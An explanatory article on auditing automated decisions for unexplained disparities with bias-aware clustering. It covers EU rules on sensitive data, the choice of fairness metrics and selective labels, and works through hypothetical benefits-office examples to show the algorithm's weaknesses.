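# Using clustering to find unexplained disparities in automated decisions, and reviewing what it finds

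## Why auditors look for disparities without group data

Organisations use algorithms to decide whom to investigate, whom to lend to and whom to invite for an interview, and these decisions can disadvantage some people more than others. Auditors usually check for this by comparing outcomes between known groups, such as women and men. They cannot do so if the organisation has not recorded who belongs to each group, and organisations in Europe often have no data on ethnicity, religion or health. Some auditors therefore use clustering, a family of statistical methods that group people by the features that are recorded. They look for clusters with unusual outcomes, and people who know the law and the service then judge what those outcomes mean.

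A hypothetical benefits office knows the age, postcode and household type of each of its 10,000 claimants, but not their ethnicity. Every year a program picks some claimants for a home visit to check that they live as they have declared. A visit is intrusive and can lead to a suspended payment, so the office wants to know which kinds of claimants are visited most. An auditor clusters the claimants by those three features, and one cluster contains 800 people under 30 who live in shared homes in two neighbouring postcodes. The program picked 240 of them (30%), compared with 736 of the other 9,200 claimants (8%).

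That gap of 22 percentage points is a *disparity*, a difference in outcomes between one set of people and the rest, whatever its cause and whether or not it is fair. A *cluster* is a set of people an algorithm has grouped because their recorded features are similar. The *bias metric* is the number the auditor compares, here 1 for a claimant the program picked and 0 for anyone else. (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that most of the research literature uses the term "fairness metric".) The disparity is the average metric inside the cluster minus the average outside it, 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. A *flag* is a report that a cluster's average differs from the average outside it.

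The office is mainly worried about *protected grounds*, the characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) lists six in the EU's non-discrimination directives: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Even if the program doesn't use ethnicity, its results can still differ by ethnicity, because a postcode can act as a *proxy*, a feature that correlates with a protected ground. A combination of features can also be a proxy, even when none of them correlates with the protected ground on its own.

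Suppose that an ethnic minority makes up 400 of the 800 people in the cluster and 1,100 of the 9,200 outside it, and that within each set the program picks minority and other claimants at the same rate. The same 976 visits then divide in two ways:

| Set of claimants | Number | Visited | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Outside the cluster | 9,200 | 736 | 8% |
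| Ethnic minority | 1,500 | 208 | 13.9% |
| Everyone else | 8,500 | 768 | 9.0% |

The lower half of the table shows *supervised bias detection*, in which the auditor names the demographic groups in advance and compares them. The upper half shows what clustering can find. The cluster gap is much wider than the ethnic gap because 1,100 members of the minority are outside the cluster and get visits at the ordinary rate. To work out one gap from the other, the office would need to know how the minority is spread across the clusters, which it does not.

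### Why the group data are missing

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, prohibits organisations in principle from processing certain sensitive data, called special categories of personal data. These categories cover ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. They partly overlap with the protected grounds. Van Bekkum finds four grounds on both lists: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not special categories, so the benefits office can already compare age groups, and it could compare women and men if it recorded gender.

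Explicit consent, which looks like the simplest exception to Article 9, is valid only if people are free to refuse, and a claimant who depends on the office for rent money may not feel free to do so. Other exceptions need a basis in EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that provided one for testing AI systems for bias.

Even with legal permission, the office would still need good data. Ethnicity has no single definition. The EU's Court of Justice has held that it rests on many factors, some of them subjective, and Van Bekkum found no settled practice on whether to ask people how they see themselves or to apply fixed criteria. If many claimants decline to answer, those who do answer may not be representative. Published statistics on ethnicity by postcode do not solve this, because they describe all residents, not just those who claim benefits. Holding the data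 also carries risks. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, from an association of privacy professionals, lists leaks, stigma and misuse, and adds that having the data does not guarantee that anyone can use them to build a non-discriminatory system.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, made a narrow exception to the prohibition. Its Article 10(5) let *providers* of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a *deployer* only uses it. High-risk systems are mainly those in listed fields such as recruitment, education and essential public services. If the benefits office had bought its program from a supplier, it was a deployer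 and could not rely on the exception. Nor could providers of systems that were not high-risk. Van Bekkum gives the example of Breeze, a Dutch dating app. National authorities required its developer to remove bias from the matching algorithm, but the exception did not apply because dating apps are not high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) of the Act with a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep the permission they had, and it now also covers deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of every other AI system or model. The regulation's preamble gives a reason close to the invented case: biased tools for scoring permit or licence applications can shut groups out of public services. Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, while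 the duties for the listed high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027.

The conditions stayed as strict as before. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. It must secure the data, restrict and document access, prevent other parties from accessing the data, delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why the data were needed. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity. *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, reports that the EU's data protection bodies supported the wider scope but asked for the words "strictly necessary" to be restored. The legislators restored them, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

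A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament must wait until the Parliament has settled its own position. The proposal has not yet changed Article 9.

The new Article 4a weakens one argument for clustering. A deployer of an AI system can no longer say that EU law rules out any test with ethnicity data, and where it can lawfully obtain good data, a supervised comparison tests for ethnic disparities far more directly. But the exception is demanding, and its first condition is a reason to try clustering early. Van Bekkum counts unsupervised learning, which includes clustering, among the techniques that need less sensitive data. He also holds that finding an effect on a specific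 ethnic group still requires data about that group, so clustering will rarely remove the need for sensitive data, but it can make the request smaller and more precise. For example, the benefits office could ask for the ethnic make-up of only the 800 flagged claimants and a sample of the rest.

In several situations, clustering may still be an auditor's only option. One is when the office's program does not count as AI. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from inputs. Van Bekkum reads this as excluding traditional rule-based software in principle, although a simple system may still qualify depending on context. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change this definition. If an official wrote the selection rule as a table of points, the office may have no exception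 to rely on.

The GDPR also requires a general legal ground for using personal data, on top of any exception for sensitive data. Van Bekkum thought the most plausible ground was the AI Act's duty on providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. The part of Article 4a that covers everyone else explicitly creates no such duty, so a deployer will probably need another ground, such as a task in the public interest. The ban on access by other parties could also keep the data from an outside auditor, depending on how regulators interpret it.

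### What clustering is supposed to add

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that publishes a free clustering tool for such audits, claims three advantages for the method. The organisation is describing its own product, and each claim holds within limits.

Searching for disparities with clustering requires no data on protected attributes. The auditor of the benefits office found the 800 claimants using only age, postcode and household type. But to interpret the cluster, someone has to learn who the people in it are. Van Bekkum allows that a test on other categories can give an initial impression of whether a system is biased, and this seems about right.

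Clustering can also find combinations of features that nobody thought to test. The OECD's *Unsupervised bias detection tool*, a catalogue entry that the OECD has not vetted, emphasizes this claim most, and includes intersectional discrimination, where disadvantage attaches to a combination of characteristics. With five age bands, 40 postcodes and six household types, the office has 51 single categories to compare but 1,200 combinations of all three features. Comparing single categories can hide who is affected. If 2,500 claimants are under 30, the whole excess of visits may fall on 800 of them, while the other 1,700 get visits at the ordinary rate. A comparison by age alone would show only a moderate effect, with 376 of the 2,500 getting visits, or 15%, against 8% of older claimants. The search can only combine features that the office has recorded, though. If officials picked people for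 visits by their surnames, and surnames had no link to age, postcode or household type, the clusters would all have similar visit rates.

The last claim is that the method works whatever system made the decisions. Algorithm Audit makes this claim for classifiers with a yes-or-no output. The tool takes a table with one row per person, containing that person's features and the bias metric, and doesn't need access to the program that produced the outcome. An auditor can therefore examine a supplier's secret model, a points-based scoring system or, by the same logic, the decisions of human officials. However, the result doesn't show how the decisions were made.

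### Is it real, whom does it affect, and is it justified?

A flag leaves three questions open, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Chance alone can produce uneven outcomes, especially in small clusters. If the program picked each claimant for a visit with a probability of 8%, a given set of 20 people would contain five or more visits about 2% of the time. An auditor who looks through a hundred such sets should therefore expect about two to have a visit rate of 25% or more by chance. The cluster of 800 is far too large for chance to produce such a rate this way, but a clustering algorithm that searches for differences will tend to find some, so the auditor has to account for the search when judging whether a difference is real.

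The flag alone does not show whether the extra visits fall disproportionately on an ethnic minority. The table above assumed that half of the cluster belonged to the minority. If the minority's share were instead 15% both inside and outside the cluster, the flag would still show 30% against 8%, but the program would visit the minority and everyone else at the same rate, 9.8%. People in the cluster, including young people in shared homes, would still receive extra visits, and the office might still consider that unfair, but there would be no disparity between ethnic groups.

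Clustering can't show whether the office's rule is justified. The office might have sound evidence that claimants in shared homes misreport their circumstances more often, or it might have only an old hunch about two postcodes. Under EU law, an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is adequately justified. The OECD entry also states that a numerical discrepancy does not establish discrimination.

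These questions also define what auditors mean by an "unexplained" disparity. Suppose someone opens the office's program and finds a single rule that picks 30% of claimants under 30 who share a home in the two postcodes, and 8% of everybody else. The rule accounts for all 22 points, but the office still does not know whether it falls mainly on an ethnic minority, or whether anyone had a good reason to write it. Until the office knows both, the disparity remains unexplained for the purposes of an audit. This can happen even with simple rules. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency selected grant holders for checks using a rule with only three inputs, yet the rule's unequal effect on students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for more than ten years, as Holstege and colleagues recount.

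## Choosing the outcome, the population and the features

Before clustering, an auditor has to decide which outcome to compare, whose records to include and which features to group people by. The benefits office's auditor compared the *selection rate*, which is how often the program picked people for a home visit. The auditor can calculate it from the program's output alone. The other common metrics count mistakes, so to calculate them the auditor also has to know which claimants were misreporting how they live.

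### Selection rates and error rates

The *false positive rate* is the share of honest claimants the program picked. The *false negative rate* is the share of misreporting claimants it missed. *Accuracy* is the share of all claimants it classified correctly.

Suppose for now that the office knows whether each claimant has misreported. Clusters A and B each contain 1,000 claimants, but misreporting is more common in A.

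| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting, picked | 360 | 90 |
| Misreporting, not picked | 40 | 10 |
| Honest, picked | 60 | 90 |
| Honest, not picked | 540 | 810 |
| **Selection rate** | 42% | 18% |
| **False positive rate** | 10% | 10% |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 10% |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 90% |

An audit of selection rates would flag cluster A, but an audit of accuracy or of either error rate would not. The reverse is true for clusters C and D.

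| | Cluster C | Cluster D |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting, picked | 160 | 80 |
| Misreporting, not picked | 40 | 120 |
| Honest, picked | 40 | 120 |
| Honest, not picked | 760 | 680 |
| **Selection rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **False positive rate** | 5% | 15% |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 60% |
| **Accuracy** | 92% | 76% |

Here the selection rates match, but an honest claimant in D is three times as likely to get a visit as an honest claimant in C.

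Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on what the decision does to people. Built In's *Could Auditing Tools Help Fight Algorithmic Bias?* gives the example of an algorithm that helps people find health insurance, where an unnecessary recommendation does little harm. A home visit is closer to a punishment, so false positives deserve more attention. Accuracy is a poor measure of either kind of mistake, because 100 needless visits lower it as much as 100 missed cases.

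Even with equal error rates, a visit in cluster B is far more likely to be needless than one in cluster A. Of the people picked, 50% were misreporting in B (90 of 180), against 86% in A (360 of 420). The argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, was partly about a similar conflict between metrics. CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* recounts that the news organisation ProPublica wanted equal error rates across racial groups, while the company behind the tool wanted a given score to mean the same thing in each group. When groups differ in how often the predicted event happens, a tool generally cannot do both. Choosing a metric is therefore a value judgement, and the people who will later review the flags should have a say in it.

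Selection rates can also differ where the true outcomes do not. Holstege and colleagues simulated people whose true outcome was decided by a coin toss, then fitted a model to predict it. The model's predictions still varied with people's features, so tests on the predictions often produced a flag, while tests on accuracy rarely did. Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on the question being asked, because the clusters did get different predictions, even though nothing about the people in them justified it.

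To compare false positive rates, the auditor also has to remove the misreporting claimants first, because a clustering tool averages a number over everyone in a cluster. If the auditor records "wrongly picked: yes or no" for all 2,000 people in clusters A and B, the averages are 6% and 9%, even though the two clusters have identical false positive rates.

### When the true outcome is missing

The office finds out whether someone misreported only by visiting them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe this as the problem of *selective labels*, in which past decisions hide the true outcome for some people. The problem is common, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, credit and financial auditing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve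 Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) includes the case of a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only for calls that staff decide to follow up. Sometimes there is no outcome to find, as when a loan applicant is rejected and never gets the chance to repay or default.

If officials visit only the people the program picked, the error rates can't be used to compare clusters. Every honest person they visit is a false positive, so among visited people the false positive rate is 100% and the false negative rate is 0% in every cluster. The office can still calculate the share of visits that uncovered misreporting, but that is a different measure.

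Visiting some people the program did not pick lets officials calculate error rates, but those rates can still be wrong. Suppose clusters E and F each contain 1,000 honest claimants and the program picks 100 of them in each cluster for a visit, so the actual false positive rate is 10% in both. Officials also follow up tips about people the program did not pick, and visit 100 more honest claimants in E and 300 more in F. Among the honest claimants visited, the false positive rate is 50% in E (100 of 200) and 25% in F (100 of 400). The 25-point gap comes entirely from officials visiting more people in F because of tips.

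Treating the people with known outcomes as if they were the whole population can be highly misleading, particularly for fairness measures, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of people who are denied bail but would not have reoffended. Because they are detained, no one can observe the mistake, so the system's measured accuracy may be too high where it matters most.

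The cleanest fix is to visit a random sample of the people the program did not select. If officials visited a random 90 of the 900 in each cluster, each of those 90 could count as ten people, and the estimate would be the correct 10%. But this means sending inspectors to people whom nobody suspects. Without random visits, an auditor can try to reweight the existing ones, but this fails if officials never visited some kinds of claimant. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that standard corrections often cannot deal with selective labels, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines another option, using a model to predict the missing outcomes. The measured gap in error rates then depends partly on how well that model works for people unlike those already visited.

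Recorded outcomes can be wrong too. In experiments, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that false labels that inflated a disadvantaged group's apparent fraud rate skewed false positive rates against that group. False labels that evened out the groups' apparent fraud rates tended to make the models fairer. An outcome can also be a bad stand-in for what the organisation cares about. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) describes health algorithms that predicted patients' future costs instead of their future needs. Black patients who needed care were less likely to get it, so they cost less. An auditor who measured accuracy against costs might find no problem with such an algorithm.

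For these reasons the selection rate is often the only usable metric. In the student grant audit, Holstege and colleagues had true outcomes for just 3,179 students, so they compared how often the rule labelled students high risk. But auditors cannot tell from a flag on selection rates whether misreporting is really more common in that cluster, as in cluster A, or the program is wrong more often there.

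### Who is in the data

Suppose the benefits office also had 300 claimants with no fixed address, on top of the 10,000 in its file, and the program picked 120 of them for visits. Their visit rate of 40% would be the highest in the system, above the 30% for the 800 people in the flagged cluster. But they have no postcode, so an auditor who deletes incomplete records would never see them. Filling in the most common postcode would also obscure the disparity. If 900 people really live there and 72 of them were visited (8%), the combined group of 1,200 would have a visit rate of 16%, which hides the 40% rate among people with no fixed address. It is safer to treat "no postcode" as its own category, and to compare the outcomes of excluded and included people before clustering.

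Gaps in records are rarely random. ehrapy's *Detection and mitigating bias in EHR data* demonstrates software for health records on a dataset of diabetes patients. Most columns in the dataset are nearly complete, but two laboratory results are often missing. Keeping only complete rows would probably leave only the patients whose doctors ordered both tests.

Some people have no score to compare. Holstege and colleagues excluded 34,050 of the 248,649 students in the 2014 data because the rule had not assessed their risk, for instance because the distance to their parents was unknown. Excluding them is defensible in a study of how the rule treats the people it scores, but it would be a mistake in a study of how the whole system of checks treats students, because officials gave unscored students low priority, which is also an outcome. The choice of sample can itself be disputed. According to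 *How to evaluate automated decision systems*, the first criticism of ProPublica by Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, was that it had used different samples for its three analyses.

The office's data includes only people who applied. If the prospect of a home visit deters some eligible people from claiming, the analysis will miss them whichever records it uses.

### Which features to group people by

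The auditor can cluster on the inputs to the decision, on background features that the decision did not use, or on both. Inputs are the natural choice for finding which combinations of them lead to harsh treatment. If the office's program uses only age, postcode and household type, those three features should account for most of the variation in visits. But the auditor may learn little from them about who the people are. Background features, such as the language a claimant requests for letters, can make an affected group easier to recognise. They are also the only choice when a supplier keeps the inputs secret. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives an example from social media, where a verified profile and the number of links in a post might together define the affected group.

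Including every available column can produce clusters that mostly reflect features unrelated to the outcome. Clustering algorithms group people who are close together, and each feature adds to the distance between them. With three relevant features and ten irrelevant ones, all independent and on the same scale, the irrelevant ones contribute 10/13, or 77%, of the average squared distance.

The original bias-aware method used one set of features to form the clusters and another to describe them. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, studied recommendation systems, which represent each user internally as a list of numbers. They clustered users on those numbers, then used a second model to find readable features that characterised each cluster. An auditor of a simple rule can do something similar by clustering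 people on the rule's inputs and describing the clusters with background features.

### Coding and scaling

The usual distance between two people is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each feature, so it depends on the units. For example, Anna is 25 with an income of €20,000, Bert is 65 with €20,100, and Carla is 27 with €21,000. The distances in the last column below are calculated after dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. The standard deviations are assumed to be 15 years for age and €8,000 for income.

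| Pair | Age difference | Income difference | Unscaled distance | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Bert | 40 years | €100 | 108 | 2.67 |
| Anna and Carla | 2 years | €1,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 |

Without scaling, one euro counts as much as one year, so Anna's nearest neighbour is a man 40 years older. Scaling the features makes Carla her nearest neighbour. An auditor who forgot to scale them could miss a disparity between age groups because the clusters would group people by income.

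Categories such as household type need converting into numbers. *One-hot coding* gives each category its own column, with 1 for the people in it and 0 for everyone else, so any two household types are equally far apart. Numbering the types 1 to 6 would put type 6 five times as far from type 1 as type 2 is, even though the numbers are arbitrary.

Scaling can undo this balance between features. If the office's claimants are spread evenly over 40 postcodes and six household types, a difference in either adds 1.4 to the distance before scaling. After each column is divided by its standard deviation, a difference in postcode adds 9.1 and a difference in household type adds 3.8, because columns for rare categories have small standard deviations. The auditor should decide deliberately whether to scale such columns. K-modes, a clustering method for categorical data, avoids the problem by counting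 mismatches.

### Adding the errors as a feature

An auditor looking for clusters with many errors might want to use the errors in the clustering. Selma Muhammad tried this for the City of Amsterdam, in experiments on two real and two synthetic datasets. She added the audited system's errors as a feature, put the other features on a common scale, and gave the errors a larger weight.

The weight given to errors involves a trade-off. Two claimants may be alike in every feature, though the program was right about one and wrong about the other. Another two may be a distance of 3 apart in their features, with the program wrong about both. The first pair is closer together if the error adds 1 to their distance, but farther apart if it adds 10. Muhammad found that too much weight produced large, uninformative clusters whose members had little in common except the presence or absence of errors. A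 better-balanced weight could isolate an error-prone group within a set of similar people.

With an extreme weight on the errors, one cluster contains all of them and the other none. The error rates then differ by 100 percentage points, but the split doesn't identify any particular group of people. Even a moderate weight affects how the clusters form, so part of the difference in error rates comes from the clustering itself, and an ordinary significance test would overstate its significance. Holstege and colleagues describe a version that groups people by their features alone and uses the bias metric to choose which cluster to split next.

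### The input file and the direction of the score

Algorithm Audit's tool takes a table of features and bias metrics as a CSV file of up to 1 GB. The features can be numbers or categories. An earlier version had users choose between the false negative rate, the false positive rate and accuracy. Users now supply the metric themselves, so they can use selection rates, but they are also responsible for restricting the population correctly.

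Algorithm Audit's manual, *Detecting higher-dimensional forms of proxy bias*, treats low scores as a disadvantage, so when selection is harmful, users should enter 0 for people the system selected and 1 for everyone else. The benefits office's auditor did the opposite and coded a visit as 1. With the manual's coding, the flagged cluster of 800 averages 0.70, against 0.92 outside it. Its score is the difference, −0.22, which correctly marks it as disadvantaged. With the auditor's coding, the cluster scores +0.22, and anyone following the manual would wrongly conclude that the program favours young people in shared homes.

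This mistake is easy to make because the paper on the tool by Holstege and colleagues uses the opposite convention, in which a higher average marks the group that the bias affects. Calculating one cluster's visit rate by hand is enough to catch the mistake.

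## How bias-aware clustering splits the data

Once the file is ready, the auditor can divide the claimants into clusters. Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering (bias-aware clustering for short) starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits a cluster in two. The bias metric determines which cluster to split next, but an ordinary clustering method determines where to split it, using only the claimants' features. Most of the procedure's blind spots come from using the bias metric to choose the cluster but not the split.

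### Cutting a cluster in two

The usual method is *k-means*, where k is the number of clusters to form. Bias-aware clustering always forms two at a time. Each cluster has a *centroid*, a point whose value on every feature is the average for the people in the cluster. The algorithm starts with two provisional centroids. It then assigns each person to the nearer one and recalculates both centroids, repeating these two steps until nobody changes clusters.

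Suppose five claimants are aged 20, 24, 28, 50 and 58, and the starting centroids are 20 and 24. In the first round, only the 20-year-old is nearer to 20, so the other four form a cluster with an average age of 40. In the second round, the claimants aged 24 and 28 are nearer to 20 than to 40, so they switch clusters. The centroids move to 24 and 54, and after that no claimant switches. With less tidy data, the result can depend on the starting centroids.

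Categories such as household type can't be averaged. *K-modes* therefore builds the centroid from the most common value of each feature, and measures a person's distance from the centroid by counting the features on which they differ (the *Hamming distance*). If the centroid is "under 30, postcode A, shared home", a claimant under 30 who shares a home in postcode B is at a distance of 1.

A feature with many categories can have no effect on k-modes clustering if the auditor has already one-hot coded the data. The most common value in a category's column is 0 unless at least half the cluster belongs to that category. With 40 postcodes, probably no postcode has a majority in either cluster, so both centroids contain 0 in all 40 columns. Every claimant has a 1 in exactly one of those columns, which adds one mismatch with each centroid, so postcode doesn't affect the split. Keeping postcode as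 a single column avoids this. Holstege and colleagues one-hot coded the student grant data before using k-modes, but their three features had only four, five and eight categories, so majorities were more likely.

### The procedure, line by line

The auditor first sets a minimum cluster size and a maximum number of attempts. The pseudocode that Holstege and colleagues published then works like this:

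1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one whose bias metric has the highest standard deviation.
3. Split it in two with k-means or k-modes.
4. Check that both new clusters reach the minimum size, and that at least one of them has an average bias metric no lower than the old cluster's.
5. If both conditions hold, replace the old cluster with the two new ones. If not, keep the old cluster and never try it again.
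6. Go back to step 2, until the attempts run out or there is no untried cluster left.

A higher average means worse treatment here. The idea behind step 2 is that a cluster with very uneven outcomes may contain one group that the system treats badly and another that it treats well. Step 3 then has to separate the two groups without using the outcomes. A related method, *LOGAN* (2020), adds a term for disparity to the quantity that k-means minimises, so its cluster assignments also depend on disparity.

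### A worked example

Suppose an auditor runs the procedure with a minimum cluster size of 150 on 1,000 claimants, 200 (20%) of whom the program picked for a visit. For a yes-or-no metric, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people with a "yes". For all 1,000 claimants, it is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.400.

| Attempt | Cluster tried | Share picked | Standard deviation | Proposed split | Kept? |
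|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people | 20% | 0.400 | 600 at 10%, 400 at 35% | Yes |
| 2 | 400 people | 35% | 0.477 | 250 at 28%, 150 at 46.7% | Yes |
| 3 | 150 people | 46.7% | 0.499 | Any | No, too small |
| 4 | 250 people | 28% | 0.449 | Any | No, too small |
| 5 | 600 people | 10% | 0.300 | 480 at 5%, 120 at 30% | No, 120 is too small |

After the first split, the cluster of 400 people has a higher standard deviation than the cluster of 600 (0.477 against 0.300), so the algorithm splits it next, into clusters of 150 and 250. Neither of these can be split again, because the smaller part would have at most 75 or 125 people, which is below the minimum size. A cluster can be split only if it has at least twice the minimum number of people.

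The 600 are large enough, but k-means happens to divide them into 480 and 120. The procedure rejects that split and does not look for another one. It therefore ends with three clusters:

| Final cluster | Share picked inside | Share picked outside | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 people | 46.7% | 15.3% | +31.4 points |
| 250 people | 28.0% | 17.3% | +10.7 points |
| 600 people | 10.0% | 35.0% | −25.0 points |

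The auditor never sees the 120 people whom the program picked at a rate of 30%, because they are inside a cluster that looks favoured. Their disparity compared with everyone else would have been 11.4 points, slightly more than that of the 250 people in the second row.

### Choosing the minimum size

The minimum size has more influence on the result than any other setting in this example. The auditor does not have to fix the number of clusters in advance, which is sometimes presented as an advantage of bias-aware clustering. Holstege and colleagues accept this in an earlier version of their paper, but point out that the minimum size affects how many clusters the procedure finds, so the auditor still chooses the number indirectly.

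To make the choice less arbitrary, they tried several minimum sizes and kept the one with the highest *Calinski-Harabasz index*. This index compares how much the bias metric varies between clusters with how much it varies within them. If B is the sum of squared differences between each person's cluster average and the overall average, and W is the sum of squared differences between each person's metric and their own cluster's average, the index for N people in K clusters is

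[B ÷ (K − 1)] ÷ [W ÷ (N − K)].

A high value means that outcomes are similar within clusters and different between them. Holstege and colleagues averaged the index over five rounds of cross-validation, each setting aside a different fifth of the data.

The index can favour hiding a badly treated group. In the worked example, a minimum of 150 gives three clusters and a minimum of 200 gives only the first two, because it blocks the second split. Leaving out the cross-validation, the index comes out like this:

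| Minimum size | Clusters | B | W | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 at 10%, 400 at 35% | 15.0 | 145.0 | 103 |
| 150 | 600 at 10%, 250 at 28%, 150 at 46.7% | 18.3 | 141.7 | 64 |

The extra split makes the clusters more distinct, raising B from 15.0 to 18.3. But the index divides B by K − 1, which halves it for three clusters and leaves it unchanged for two, so the index falls. An auditor who followed the index would choose a minimum size of 200 and report a cluster of 400 people with a rate of 35%, without learning that 150 of them had a rate of nearly 47%. The index is reasonable for summarizing the data compactly, but an auditor looking for small groups that fare badly should also check the results for smaller minimum sizes.

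For the 2014 student data, the candidate minimum cluster sizes were 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students. Even at the lowest setting, a group of 4,000 students could not have formed its own cluster, however often the rule labelled them high risk. For the smaller 2019 population, the candidates started at 1,000. The right minimum depends partly on statistics, because small clusters give unreliable averages, and partly on how large a group the organisation is prepared to overlook.

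### Placing new people in the clusters

To check the clusters on held-out data later, the auditor needs a rule for assigning people who were not in the original clustering. Holstege and colleagues note that the 2021 method did not specify one. They assign each new person to the cluster with the nearest centroid, using ordinary distance for k-means and the number of mismatches for k-modes.

This rule does not always reproduce the original splits. Suppose the first split, on age alone, gives centroids at 30 and 60. The boundary between them is 45, so a 42-year-old in the original data goes into the younger cluster. The procedure then splits the older cluster in two, with centroids at 50 and 75. A new claimant aged 42 is 12 years from the centroid at 30 but only 8 from the one at 50, so the rule assigns them to a different cluster from the original 42-year-old.

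If many people are close to a boundary, the cluster the auditor tests is not quite the one the procedure found. The auditor can measure this mismatch by applying the nearest-centroid rule to the original data and counting how many people change clusters. Assigning new people to clusters by repeating the original sequence of splits would avoid the mismatch.

### It returns clusters even when there is nothing to find

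Every split meets the second condition in step 4, which requires at least one of the new clusters to have an average as high as the old one. The condition therefore does not limit the procedure to splits that bring it closer to a badly treated group. The old cluster's average is a weighted average of the two new ones, so it cannot be higher than both. For example, if a cluster of 400 people with an average of 35% is split in two, either both new clusters average exactly 35% or one of them averages more.

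Only the minimum size and the limit on attempts can stop the splitting. If the program picked claimants for visits by lottery, the procedure would still divide them into clusters, and the clusters' visit rates would differ by chance. With 1,000 claimants, a 20% chance of a visit for each, and six final clusters of about 167 people, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 8 points apart. In simulations where everybody's metric came from the same distribution, Holstege and colleagues found that the procedure still returned clusters whose metrics differed substantially in the data used to form them. The number of clusters is therefore not evidence of bias, and a separate test is needed to tell whether the differences between them are real.

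The condition could reject some splits if it compared disparities instead of averages. Algorithm Audit's package reports its scores as disparities. Its example splits three people into two clusters, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. In the worked example, the cluster of 400 has a disparity of 25 points (35% against 10%). If it were split into two clusters of 200, both still at 35%, each would have a disparity of about 19 points, because the people outside it would now include the other 200. A condition on disparities would reject this pointless split. It would still allow the first split of a lottery, though, because two clusters that make up the whole population have opposite disparities, so one is always zero or more.

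One advantage of accepting every split is that bias-aware clustering can find disparities that appear only after a further split. Suppose the program picks 30% of young people in shared homes and 30% of older people living alone, but only 10% of young people living alone and 10% of older people in shared homes, with 250 people in each group. If the first split is by age, both halves have a rate of 20%, and a stricter procedure might stop there. Bias-aware clustering continues, and a second split by household type separates the 30% groups from the 10% groups.

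### It looks first at clusters near 50%

For a yes-or-no metric, the standard deviation in step 2 cannot serve its purpose of finding clusters that contain both well-treated and badly treated people. It equals √(p(1 − p)), so it depends only on p, the cluster's overall rate. It is highest at a rate of 50%, where it equals 0.5, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

In one cluster of 2,000 claimants, the program might pick everybody with the same probability, 30%. In another cluster of 2,000, it might pick 19 of 1,900 people (1%) and 41 of the other 100 (41%), for an overall rate of 3%.

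| | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share picked | 30% | 3% |
| Standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Share of the variance due to a difference between groups | 0% | 26% |

The procedure tries the first cluster before the second, even though there is nothing to find in the first and the second contains 100 people who are 41 times as likely to get a visit as the rest. This matters for audits of inspections and fraud checks, where most people are never picked and so most clusters have low rates.

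If the auditor allows only five or ten attempts, the procedure may use them all on clusters with rates closer to 50% before it reaches the second cluster. If the limit is high enough for the procedure to try every cluster, the order no longer matters. In the pseudocode, the splits use only features, the condition on averages always holds, and the size condition doesn't depend on outcomes. An auditor who set such a high limit could therefore replace the record of visits with coin tosses and get exactly the same clusters, given the same minimum size and starting centroids.

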